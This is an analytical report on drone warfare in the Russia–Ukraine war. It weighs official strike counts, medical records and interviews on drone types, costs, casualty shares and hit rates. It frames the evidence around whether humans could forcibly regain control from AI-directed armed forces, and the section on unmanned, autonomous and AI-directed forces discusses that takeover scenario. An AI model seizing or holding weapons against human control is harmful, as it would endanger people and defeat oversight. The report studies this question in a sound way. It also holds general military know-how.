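# Drone Warfare in the Russia–Ukraine War as Evidence about Automated Militaries

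## The weapons, the war and the question asked of them

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The two countries were still at war in December 2026. By then Russia held about 19 per cent of Ukraine, according to AFP's *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, which uses data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front daily. Much of that territory is Crimea and the parts of the eastern Donbas region that pro-Russian separatists ran before the invasion.

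Both armies rely on unmanned systems (vehicles and weapons with no person aboard) on a scale that no earlier war approached. Most are small aircraft, the usual meaning of "drone", and others are boats and ground vehicles. For 2 December 2026 alone, the Ukrainian General Staff counted 8,836 Russian kamikaze drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026).

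### The types of weapon

The simplest drone is a scout, often a shop-bought quadcopter, that hovers near the enemy and sends back video. This video makes older weapons much more effective. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews and published by the Australian Army's research centre, describes gunners who use such video to correct their fire, so that a target that once took dozens of rounds now takes a few.

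The most common attack drone at the front is the FPV ("first-person view") drone. According to the online journal Just Security, its pilot wears a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera and guides the drone to its target, where it explodes. Its range is 1 to 50 kilometres, depending on the link between pilot and drone, according to razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool*. The enemy can jam a radio link with noise. A fibre-optic drone can't be jammed because the pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin glass cable that unreels behind it. The cable also works in cellars and tunnels where radio fails, but the spool is heavy and the cable snags on trees. Molloy's interviewees recall drones that had to slow down in the woods of Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian soldiers brought them down with shotguns.

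Heavy bomber drones, which Ukrainians nickname "Baba Yaga", drop their load and fly home to be used again. They also lay mines and bring food, water and ammunition to trenches that trucks can't reach. Molloy puts the payload at up to 15 kilograms, while *Mapping the MilTech War*, a 2026 study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues from the French institute Ifri, puts it at 20 to 40 kilograms.

Farther from the front, one-way attack drones do work that once needed missiles or aircraft. Russia sends Shaheds, an Iranian design it now builds itself, against Ukrainian cities and power stations, while Ukraine sends its own models against oil refineries and arms factories deep inside Russia. Ukraine also rapidly expanded its mid-range drone force in 2026. These drones hit fuel depots, command posts, air defences and supply trucks 20 to 200 kilometres behind the line, according to Kyiv Independent's *How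 Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

Interceptor drones are built to destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine uses some models against Shaheds and others against slow reconnaissance drones, and crews depend on radar to find both. President Volodymyr Zelensky has put the interceptors' average success rate at over 60 per cent, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

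At sea, Ukraine has used unmanned boats to fight a navy far larger than its own. Some carry explosives into a ship's hull, while others carry rockets, air-defence weapons or smaller drones, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*. Zelensky and Ukraine's security service said that seven of the boats sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* near Benghazi, Libya, on 22 November 2026, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026*. A Russian blogger close to the Kremlin claimed that there were 12 to 14 boats.

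Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay or clear mines, and a few carry weapons. Kostiuk and colleagues still called them experimental in early 2026 because they struggle over the last stretch to the front, where drones easily spot them and radio links fail.

The prices below are rough, and their sources vary in quality. The weakest figure, for ground robots, comes from a private web page, *Sheet XIII · Appendix*.

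| Weapon | Rough price (US dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a radio link | 300–400 | Just Security |
| 50 km spool of cable for a fibre-optic drone | 2,500 in May 2026, up from 300 | Kyiv Independent |
| Hornet, a mid-range attack drone | 5,000 | Kyiv Independent |
| Heavy bomber drone | 20,000 | Molloy |
| Shahed-type one-way attack drone | at least 35,000 | Kyiv Independent |
| The same, by higher estimates | 40,000–70,000 | razomua.media |
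| Interceptor drone | 1,000–5,000 | Molloy |
| Magura V5 unmanned boat | 300,000 | Defence Blog |
| Ground robot for supply | 15,000–20,000 | *Sheet XIII · Appendix* |
| For comparison, one Patriot air-defence missile | over 3 million | C4ISRNET |

A defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends about 85 dollars for every dollar the attacker spent, while one who uses an interceptor drone spends less than the attacker. But unit prices make drones look cheaper than they are, because they leave out the pilot, the radar, the relay aircraft and the drones that missed.

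### How the war changed

In the spring of 2022 Russian armour drove on Kyiv in long columns, and Ukraine responded with artillery, anti-tank missiles and a small number of large Turkish drones. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of front-line drones up to 2025 into eight phases. In the first, Ukrainian units used shop-bought quadcopters to see such columns from 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and Ukrainian crews fitted stronger antennas. FPV drones arrived in early 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from several tons to a size that a soldier could carry. Tanks still fought tanks in this period. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander, Valentyn Bohdanov, compared those fights to boxers trading punches. When Reuters met him in February 2026, his T-72 was under netting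 near the front, used as a fixed gun.

Drones became a mass weapon in 2024. Ukrainian firms built about two million FPV drones that year, partly to make up for a shortage of artillery shells, and brigades formed their own drone companies. A kill zone developed along the front, a belt on both sides of the line where drones can find and strike anything that moves. Supply convoys could no longer drive through large parts of it, and infantry began moving in groups of two or three. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 per cent by 2025.

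Drones guided by fibre-optic cable appeared during this phase and came to characterise the next. A Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhiy Beskrestnov, documented the first Russian ones in March 2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022 but found the cable too expensive. Russia raised production from November 2024, and by 2025 both sides flew such drones in large numbers. Ground robots also spread, because drones threatened vehicles. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv said this threat had pushed the average time to evacuate a wounded soldier beyond three days. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in January 2026.

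None of this froze the front in 2025. Russian infantry slipped between Ukrainian positions in tiny groups, and Russia gained 1,874 square miles (about 4,850 square kilometres) over the year. From January to October 2026 it gained 46 square miles (about 120 square kilometres). Both figures are ISW's, reported by Wall Street Journal journalists in the Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). Analysts differ on the cause. George Barros of ISW credits Ukraine's mid-range strikes on Russian supply routes. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives great weight to Russia's loss of Starlink, the satellite internet service its units had used to steer drones at long range. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) already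 described the effect on attacks against distant Ukrainian logistics. Since both changes came within a few months of each other, the territorial figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Armoured vehicles returned in September 2026 in Operation Vivaldi, near the town of Lyman. Ukrainian mid-range drones first wore down Russian supply lines, then Ukrainian units struck the Russian drone pilots as infantry and armour advanced. The corps commander, Andriy Biletskiy, claimed 107 square miles retaken by mid-October. Barros took the operation as proof that heavy vehicles can move again once an army has prepared the ground like this, but he added that the corps was among Ukraine's best and had ample resources.

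After October, Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, reported ISW's judgement that Russia had lost the initiative in much of the theatre. Russia made a net gain of 19.89 square kilometres in November, according to Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of ISW's data. Russian forces took or consolidated 196.51 square kilometres, and Ukrainian forces freed or cleared 214.21, though the difference between these totals does not match the net figure. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated about 36 per cent of the ground that Russia captured. Russian commanders also launched more armoured assaults, hoping autumn weather would cover them, but made no significant gains.

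Small groups on foot still did much of the attacking. Near Lyman, a Ukrainian brigade reported infiltrators in groups of two to four and increased Russian use of fixed-wing drones as the ground froze (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). The heaviest fighting centred on Dobropillia, a small town in the Donetsk region where Russia sought a breakthrough while the Trump administration brokered a new round of talks (Meduza, 2026, *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle*).

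### Unmanned, autonomous and AI-directed

Writers on the war often use these three words interchangeably. "Unmanned" means only that no one is aboard. An ordinary FPV drone is unmanned, but a person flies it the whole way, and it cannot guide itself to a target if it loses the pilot or the link.

"Autonomous" describes a function that a machine performs without live human input, so the word is useful only when the function is named. A drone may hold its course alone and still need a person to pick the target. The Kyiv Independent reports that the Hornet, a mid-range drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, can engage targets semi-autonomously. In May 2026 the Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard published footage of Hornets hunting supply trucks on the highways around occupied Mariupol, up to 160 kilometres behind the front. However much of the flight the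 software handled, people in the corps had sent the drones there to serve their army's purposes.

In an AI-directed force, AI systems would control weapons, command, supply and production, with no people running them. No such force exists in Ukraine. Kostiuk and colleagues found that software there mostly speeds up data sorting, target recognition and navigation, while human operators keep the lethal decisions. They describe a race to build software that would take in the video of every scout and assign targets to FPV drones, ground robots and guns within seconds. Even that software would automate only command over a stretch of front, and people would still handle recruitment, repair and factories. Even careful work can use the word "autonomous" loosely, as their own chapter on "the rise of autonomous warfare" deals largely with weapons that people steer.

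### The question and the evidence

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI look to this war when asking whether humans could take back control by force if AI systems came to hold large numbers of robots and weapons. Some of them see Ukraine as a sign that humans would lose, since cheap machines there already kill soldiers in great numbers and make it deadly to move in the open. But an AI-directed force would also have to choose targets without pilots, replace its losses without human workers and occupy territory. On that last point, Molloy repeats what she calls an army cliché, that a drone cannot hold ground; a person, a vehicle or a robot has to stand on it. The war provides much more evidence about whether machines can kill than about whether they could do these jobs on their own.

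That evidence comes from people with different jobs and motives. Ministries and general staffs count strikes and losses. Drone crews tell interviewers what worked and what failed. Records of jamming show how machines behave when they lose the link to their pilots, and combat reports describe what software has done by itself and what ground robots have done without infantry beside them. Production and staffing figures show how many people each drone requires. Long-range and naval campaigns can be judged by the refineries set on fire and the ships sunk, and the movement of the front can be traced on maps. Earlier wars and military exercises provide a comparison.

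These sources sometimes disagree, often without any of them being wrong. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited interceptor drones with more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed over Kyiv in February 2026, while Beskrestnov credited them with about 30 per cent of the Russian attack drones in the large raid of 13 and 14 May. The first figure covers a well-defended capital for a month, and the second covers the whole country for two days. Sources also differ because some have an interest in the figures they report. Kyiv's count of 54,000 Russians killed or severely wounded in October is a count of its enemy's losses, and Wall Street Journal reporters could not verify it. Molloy interviewed Ukrainians and Australians but no Russian drone crews. Kostiuk and colleagues could not get technical data from some of the companies they approached, and they warn that tactical lessons can go out of date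 within weeks.

The kinds of evidence are also hard to separate, because testimony can look like a statistic. In Kostiuk and colleagues' study, the paragraph stating that drones' share of casualties rose to 70 or 80 per cent has one footnote, to an interview with a platoon commander. Reuters then reported the figure as the finding of a French institute.

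## Official counts of what drones hit

The belief that drones now cause most of the deaths in Ukraine rests mainly on Ukrainian figures. Ukraine's government publishes monthly totals of what its drones have hit and rewards units that supply evidence of the hits. The most useful Russian figures come from army doctors, who recorded what had wounded their patients.

### How Ukraine counts a strike

Ukrainian drone crews film their strikes, and the video goes into Delta, the army's battlefield command software. Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, then checks the video, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Each confirmed strike earns the unit points to spend on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Units used points to order ground robots worth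 almost 1.9 billion hryvnias (about 42.5 million dollars) in the first seven months of 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (2026).

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence adds in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) that the points help it identify the most effective weapons and units and spread their methods. But units earn new drones by submitting videos of their strikes, which gives them good reason to film everything, log doubtful hits and go after whatever scores well. Units also earn points for completed ground-robot missions, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV (2026), so the scheme influences more than strikes. The government both publishes and checks the totals, and UK Defence Journal notes in *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year*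 (2026) that nobody has independently verified them.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said the official count covers only strikes that drones filmed or troops on the ground recorded, according to Forces News' *Drone kills* (2026). It leaves out Russians who died out of sight in buildings or bunkers, so he thought the real number could be much higher.

The gap is probably wider for other weapons. Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine had verified about 92,500 Russian casualties over the winter of 2025–26, of which drones caused 88,898, according to the Odessa Journal. The rest were artillery hits caught on video, and all came from units enrolled in the points programme. Drones therefore caused 96 per cent of the casualties recorded on camera. The total leaves out casualties from shelling with no drone overhead and from mines that go off at night. When a drone spots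 for the guns, the kill counts as artillery's.

Other errors push the total up. Two crews can film the same burning truck, or one crew can log a vehicle that another disabled an hour earlier. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch for drone units, reported 23,441 "unique" targets for November 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s USF strike nearly 23,500 enemy targets in November*. The word "unique" suggests that the branch tries to remove duplicates. The ministry's headline totals are counts of strikes, which can include several on the same target.

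Videos also can't show whether a wounded soldier later returns to duty. The Unmanned Systems Forces counted 8,473 soldiers among those November targets and listed 4,868 of them as killed, which leaves more than four in ten as wounded. *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (Levytska, 2026) quotes the ministry describing its monthly figures as "irrecoverable and sanitary" losses. Sanitary losses are soldiers who leave their unit for treatment, and many of them return. The total therefore overstates Russia's permanent losses, even if every video is genuine.

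### More strikes, but no more casualties

Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026). Its claimed total for 2026 passed a million by mid-July. These totals count only drones that hit something. The table shows the ministry's monthly strikes, the number of Russians it says drones killed or seriously wounded, and, in the last column, the ratio of the two. The casualty figures come from Levytska for January to March and from the Romanian news agency Mediafax (2026) for April to June.

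| Month in 2026 | Verified drone strikes | Russians killed or seriously wounded | Casualties per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,570 | 28 |
| February | 105,300 | 26,200 | 25 |
| March | 157,200 | 34,000 | 22 |
| April | 160,729 | 33,961 | 21 |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 | 17 |
| June | 200,218 | 27,072 | 14 |

Strikes nearly doubled over six months, but casualties were lower at the end of the period than at the start. The ministry called June its most productive month, though by its own figures drones caused fewer casualties among Russian soldiers in June than in any month since February.

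Part of the explanation is that the ministry also counts strikes on motorcycles, trucks, radars, command posts, ground robots and other drones. It separately claimed to have neutralised more than 260,000 Russian drones by 11 August, although it did not say that Ukrainian drones brought them all down. Crews may also have had fewer soldiers to aim at, since Russian infantry moved in ever smaller groups, and more units may have joined the scheme or filmed more carefully. Over the previous winter, by contrast, the focus had shifted towards soldiers rather than equipment, according to Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. The published totals don't show how much each cause contributed. A million strikes is a poor guide to how much damage drones did, because a parked motorcycle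 and an air-defence launcher each count as one strike.

The casualty figures are more consistent. By late October the ministry put the year's total at 302,000, and the monthly figures add up to within a few hundred of that with July's 30,272 included. President Zelensky gave the July figure and said it covered only cases with "clear video evidence", according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukrainian drones seriously injured or killed more than 30,000 front-line Russian troops*.

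Some apparent conflicts between official figures can be explained. Fedorov gave 27,313 casualties for February, and the ministry later gave about 26,200. The later figure is 96 per cent of the earlier one, so Fedorov had probably included the filmed artillery hits. *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) reports that Syrskyi gave 33,019 for December 2025 while Zelensky gave 35,000, and artillery plus rounding could account for that gap as well. This is good evidence that officials keep one set of records and add it up correctly, but it is no evidence that each record is right.

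### Shares of strikes, casualties and equipment

Three different percentages circulate as "the drones' share", and they measure different things.

The highest official figure is for drones' share of strikes. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, by then a former minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. *Losses by russian in 2025, Ukrainian tasks for 2026* (JoinUArmy, 2026) puts the equivalent figure for 2025 at above 80 per cent of targets hit. Counts that depend on video favour drones because drones carry their own cameras, so some of the gap between drones and guns comes from how strikes are recorded.

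Drones' share of casualties is lower. In September 2026 Ukraine's General Staff put total Russian losses at 46,230, and the ministry attributed 32,739 of them, about 71 per cent, to drones.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, attribute 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones in their study of the fighting in 2024, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*. A hit is usually not enough to destroy a tank, and if a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, the loss could be credited to either weapon.

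Officials and journalists often use drones' share of targets hit and their share of Russian losses interchangeably. In June 2026 the ministry wrote in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) that drones accounted for more than 90 per cent of "enemy targets hit". The same day, Oliynyk (2026), in *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*, quoted Fedorov as saying "over 90% of enemy losses". In August, NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* gave the 95 per cent figure as a share of Russian losses along the front. That version is inconsistent with Kyiv's own numbers. If drones had caused 95 per cent of September's losses, all other weapons together would have caused about 2,300, but the ministry's count leaves 13,491 for them.

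The 71 per cent figure also has a weakness, because it combines numbers from two separate systems. The ministry counts videos in Delta, while the General Staff estimates total losses, and UK Defence Journal treats the two as different measurements. They may also cover different injuries. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *1,500,000 — the cost of aggression that russia is trying to hide* (2026) defines the army's running total, which passed 1.5 million in September, simply as killed and wounded, but the drone count covers only the killed and seriously wounded. If the General Staff includes light wounds, drones' true share is higher than 71 per cent.

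The ratio looks unstable over a longer period. The General Staff estimated 418,170 Russian losses in 2025, or about 34,850 a month. The 16,262 Russians whom drones hit in July 2025 equal 47 per cent of that average, the nearly 25,000 in October about 72 per cent, and the 33,019 in December 95 per cent. Nine months later the share was back at 71 per cent. Drones surely became more deadly in late 2025, but it's hard to believe that their share of losses doubled in five months and then fell by a quarter. More units joining the count would explain some of the rise, and a change in the General Staff's estimates would explain some of the fall.

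Outside estimates of total losses are of limited use for checking official counts of what drones hit. The British defence ministry's figure of 415,000 Russian casualties for 2025 is so close to Kyiv's 418,170 that it may have come from Kyiv. *Russian casualties in Ukraine top 1.2 million, report says* (Berry, 2026) describes a report that put Russian killed, injured and missing at over 1.2 million by January 2026. That estimate can be used to check the total, but not what caused the casualties.

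### Where "70 to 80 per cent" came from

The most repeated estimate is that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, gave that range for the killed and injured of both armies in January 2026, according to Politico's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), which reports no method. Unnamed Western officials gave the same range for both sides in Online.UA's *Not artillery. Experts named the "dominant killer" on the front*. The range also appears, for Russian casualties only, in OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Warsaw think tank, and in work by Kostiuk and colleagues, who cite a platoon commander.

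OSW's footnote cites a New York Times article of March 2025. Roman Kostenko, a member of parliament and a colonel in Ukraine's security service, told the paper that drones inflicted about 70 per cent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Commanders said the share reached 80 per cent in some battles. OSW's range therefore combines Kostenko's figure for the whole war with the commanders' figure for some battles, and its text does not mention the difference.

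Kostenko also said that spring that drones accounted for 65 per cent of the Russian soldiers killed and 75 per cent of the equipment destroyed, citing "last year's statistics", according to Ukrinform's *Kostenko: Ukrainian drones eliminated 65% of Russian soldiers*. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone brigade, put drones' share of Russian losses at "up to 65%" in April 2025, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Account for Up to 65% of Russian Casualties, Commander Says*. The two men may well have been repeating one official figure for 2024.

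The Latvian estimate could still be independent, since an intelligence service might have data that it can't publish. But its range stayed the same from March 2025 to January 2026, while Ukraine's monthly count of Russians hit by drones doubled, and a new measurement would probably have given a different range.

OSW's other main figure, that drones destroy nearly 85 per cent of military targets at the front, is even less well sourced. The footnote cites an Interfax-Ukraine article about a French general's views, and the article's headline gives 80 per cent.

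RUSI's estimate at least rests on the researchers' own fieldwork. Watling and Reynolds visited five brigades and some assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025, and they describe their report as field notes, not an academic study. They attribute 60 to 70 per cent of equipment losses to drones, which is lower than Kostenko's 75 per cent. Both estimates probably draw on what Ukrainian soldiers believed they had destroyed, though the researchers had less reason than Kostenko to round up.

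### What doctors recorded

Surgeons' records of wounds are the best available check on the official counts because they don't depend on video or points. Little of this data is public, and much of it describes a single unit or hospital.

Major General Kostiantyn Humeniuk, Ukraine's chief military surgeon, said that fragments caused 81.3 per cent of wounds and bullets 18.7 per cent, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2025). The fragment figure, which people quote as evidence about drones, is an upper limit on the share of wounds drones caused, because shells, mortars, mines and glide bombs also produce fragments. If drones had caused 80 per cent of wounds, Russia's artillery would have caused almost none. The figures leave out soldiers who died before reaching a surgeon, and their injuries might show a different pattern.

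Local figures vary widely. The chief medical officer of a battalion in Ukraine's 93rd Mechanized Brigade told the Kyiv Independent that about 90 per cent of all injuries were shrapnel wounds from FPV drones. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, reported 70 per cent for one unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, where the patients included civilians, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*. A Ukrainian military-medicine group called Noble Slave attributed 26.3 per cent of the combat deaths in its data from January to September 2024 to FPV drones. Shertz, an American emergency doctor and former special forces medic, cites the figure in *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine* but warns that the group had not explained how it collected the data or from how many casualties. The figure covers Ukrainian dead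 and leaves out bombs dropped from drones, so it doesn't refute Kostenko's 65 per cent for the same year, but the gap between the two is a reason not to trust either very far.

The largest sample comes from Russian military doctors, who asked about 6,000 wounded soldiers what had hit them and published the answers in the Russian defence ministry's medical journal in March 2025. Drones accounted for more than 75 per cent of injuries, artillery for 20 and small arms for 4, according to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025). The doctors had no motive to exaggerate the effect of Ukrainian drones, but their study covered only quiet periods, when neither side was attacking. The same team's earlier study of active fighting found that 94.4 per cent of injuries came from shrapnel and blast, but it did not separate drones from artillery.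 Both studies also omit soldiers who died before reaching a doctor, and a soldier in a trench may not know whether a mortar or a drone hit him.

Later reports of the finding left out its limit to quiet periods. *Over 75% of Russian occupiers' injuries are caused by Ukrainian UAV strikes*, an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, applies the figure to injuries "during the war against Ukraine". In June 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* gave 75, 20 and 5 per cent as the split of Russian casualties for May. These figures are so close to the Russian doctors' result that they may come from the same study, with a new date.

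Kasimov and colleagues, also Russian military doctors, found in *Impact of combat conditions on casualties and surgical care* (2025) that drones had injured three-quarters of the patients who reached the more specialised hospitals. They also found that as fighting conditions changed, the proportion of minor wounds rose by 49.9 per cent and the proportion of severe wounds fell by 15.4 per cent. The two teams' agreement on the share of injuries caused by drones is encouraging, although they may have studied some of the same patients.

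This finding matters for Ukraine's count because a reviewer watching a video may record a man as "seriously wounded" when a Russian surgeon would list him as lightly hurt. Humeniuk's experience with Ukrainian patients suggests the opposite trend. Ukrinform's *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries* reports him as saying that fewer wounded men now return to service because isolated minor wounds are becoming rarer. Both accounts may be right for their own side, since the two armies sort and treat their wounded differently.

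Overall, the medical evidence supports the claim that drones had become the main cause of wounds by 2025, probably accounting for well over half. It does not support figures of 90 or 95 per cent for either army as a whole.

### Two tallies of the same robots

Russian ground robots are one of the few kinds of target on which Ukraine's two counting systems can be compared. In November 2026 Kyiv said its forces had hit more than 4,000 of them since January (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's tally for the whole war was 3,213 on 23 November.

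The General Staff began publishing this category only on 3 May 2026, with an opening total of 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026). That total may have missed robots from the early months. The General Staff also counts robots destroyed, while the larger figure counts robots hit, and one robot can take several hits. A supply robot stuck in the mud is an easy target for every crew in range, and each crew that films a strike on it can claim points. These explanations are reasonable, but "4,000 hit" still doesn't mean 4,000 robots lost. Even if every robot on the General Staff's list dated from 2026, the larger figure would exceed the list's total by a quarter.

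The systems' counts are closer for aircraft. The ministry's July figures average about 1,950 Russian drones destroyed a day, and the General Staff claimed 1,835 for 14 August. One day is a small sample, and the categories may differ.

The robot figures give a rough idea of how far a strike count can exceed actual losses. If the casualty count were also 25 per cent too high, drones' share of Russian losses in September 2026 would fall from 71 per cent to about 57. The error for people could be smaller, because a death caught on video is rarely counted twice, or larger, because nobody can tell from the air how badly a survivor is hurt.

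## Interviews and first-hand accounts from drone units

Ukraine's official counts include only the drones that hit something, not those that crashed, lost their signal or exploded in an empty field. Three studies draw on conversations with pilots and their commanders, who know about these failures, and a foreign volunteer has published statistics from his own team. These sources give a rough hit rate (the share of launched drones that strike their intended target) and describe the work that drones still left to artillery, armour and infantry.

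### Who the researchers talked to

Watling and Reynolds visited the five brigades in their February 2025 study partly to find out where Western military aid could improve. That aim may have influenced the answers, because an officer short of shells has good reason to tell researchers from London that drones are not enough.

Watling went back several times in 2025 and published RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that October. "Combined arms" means using infantry, tanks, artillery and other branches together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. He stayed in regular contact with brigades along the front but focused on three assault regiments or battalions, two drone regiments and two brigades that try out new equipment. He chose these units because they had done unusually well, and wrote that he was not trying to describe how most units fight. He spoke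 to people at every level from the platoon upwards, and withheld unit names and equipment numbers for security.

Molloy's interviews were semi-structured, so she prepared topics but could follow up on the answers. None lasted more than an hour. Some of the Ukrainians had flown drones or supported the crews, and others designed or built drones. The Australians were officials and specialists. Only 20 of the 38 interviews needed translation from Ukrainian, so the number of people with front-line experience is probably well below 38.

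Molloy then coded the transcripts for recurring themes, which shows what interviewees often bring up but does not measure how often those things happen. Her paper's headline statistics, such as the claim that drones provide 86 per cent of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data, are footnoted rather than attributed to a numbered interviewee, so they apparently don't come from the interviews. They also need checking, because she describes the growth in Ukraine's annual drone output from 5,000 to 4.5 million as 900 per cent, when it is 900-fold.

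Jakub Jajcay, a former officer in Slovak elite units, volunteered on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) covers only one team in one hard-fought sector. But he counted the failures and sorted many of them by cause, so we can use his numbers to check the other accounts.

### How many drones hit

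Watling and Reynolds reported that 20 to 40 per cent of FPV drones reached their target. Jajcay's team hit its target in 43 per cent of sorties. He counted a hit only if the drone reached the right target and its charge exploded. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent, so the team must have declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests.

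The 43 per cent looks better than the RUSI figure, but Jajcay counted sorties, which leaves out drones that never took off. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, although a software update sometimes fixed it. In 10 per cent of sorties, in addition to the 43 per cent, the drone struck its target but failed to explode. Of every 100 drones delivered to a team like his, about 75 would take off, 40 would reach their target and 32 would explode on it. The share reaching their target, 40 per cent, is at the top of Watling and Reynolds' range.

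A simple chain of probabilities explains why the rate is so low even when no single step goes very badly. Suppose that 80 per cent of drones fly, 60 per cent of those keep their link to the pilot, 70 per cent of those find and strike the target, and 80 per cent of those detonate. The share that succeeds is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27,

or about 3.7 drones for each hit. These numbers are illustrative, but Jajcay's figures produce a similar chain.

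| Step | Illustrative share | Share from Jajcay's figures |
|---|---|---|
| The drone takes off | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| It keeps its link | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The pilot finds and strikes the target | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| The warhead detonates | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Hits per drone | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Drones per hit | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent, which leaves at most 63 per cent. Drones reached the target in 53 per cent of all sorties and exploded in 43 per cent. These figures differ greatly from the illustrative chain only in the third step. Most of his team's sorties went after targets that another weapon had already struck, and these were probably easier to find and hit than a moving truck.

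The shares can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each is a share of the drones that survived the previous step. Combining figures for jamming losses in one sector with figures for pilots in another could give a badly wrong result.

Improving only one step in the chain has a limited effect. If the link were perfect and nothing else changed, the illustrative rate would rise from 27 to 45 per cent, and an army would still need 2.2 drones for each hit. Reaching 86 per cent would require each of the four steps to succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Fibre-optic cable or software that steers the last stretch of the flight can help with the second and third steps, but not with a faulty fuse.

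National figures for 2025 imply a similar hit rate. Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits, and Molloy estimates that the army used more than 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million over the year. That is one hit for every 2.9 drones, or 34 per cent. The three rough estimates are therefore similar, although all of them ultimately come from Ukrainian units.

The figures agree less closely than they appear to. Some drones fly home and strike again, so they add many hits to the total but few losses. One is the Vampire, a heavy bomber that Molloy describes as the most effective strike system of 2025 by the government's points data. The rate for FPV drones alone is therefore probably below 34 per cent. On the other hand, the official total leaves out hits that nobody filmed.

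The consumption figure is also weak. Molloy gives about 10,000 drones a month for 2024, or 120,000 for the year, but Ukrainian firms built around two million FPV drones that year. The two figures must count different things. If Ukraine had used all 4.5 million FPV drones that Molloy says its industry was producing each year by 2025, the ratio would be 5.5 drones per hit. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* gives 4.5 million as a target for 2025, so actual use was probably lower.

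Even the number of hits is uncertain. According to Ukrinform's *Uncrewed systems forces see hit rate up by 8% in April*, Syrskyi reported more than 83,000 targets hit in April 2025, but the official total for the year averages only about 68,000 a month. Drone use grew during 2025, so April should not have been above average, and Syrskyi may have used a wider count than the annual total does. The headline is also misleading, because the number of targets hit rose by 8 per cent, not the hit rate. The number can rise while the rate falls if crews launch enough extra drones.

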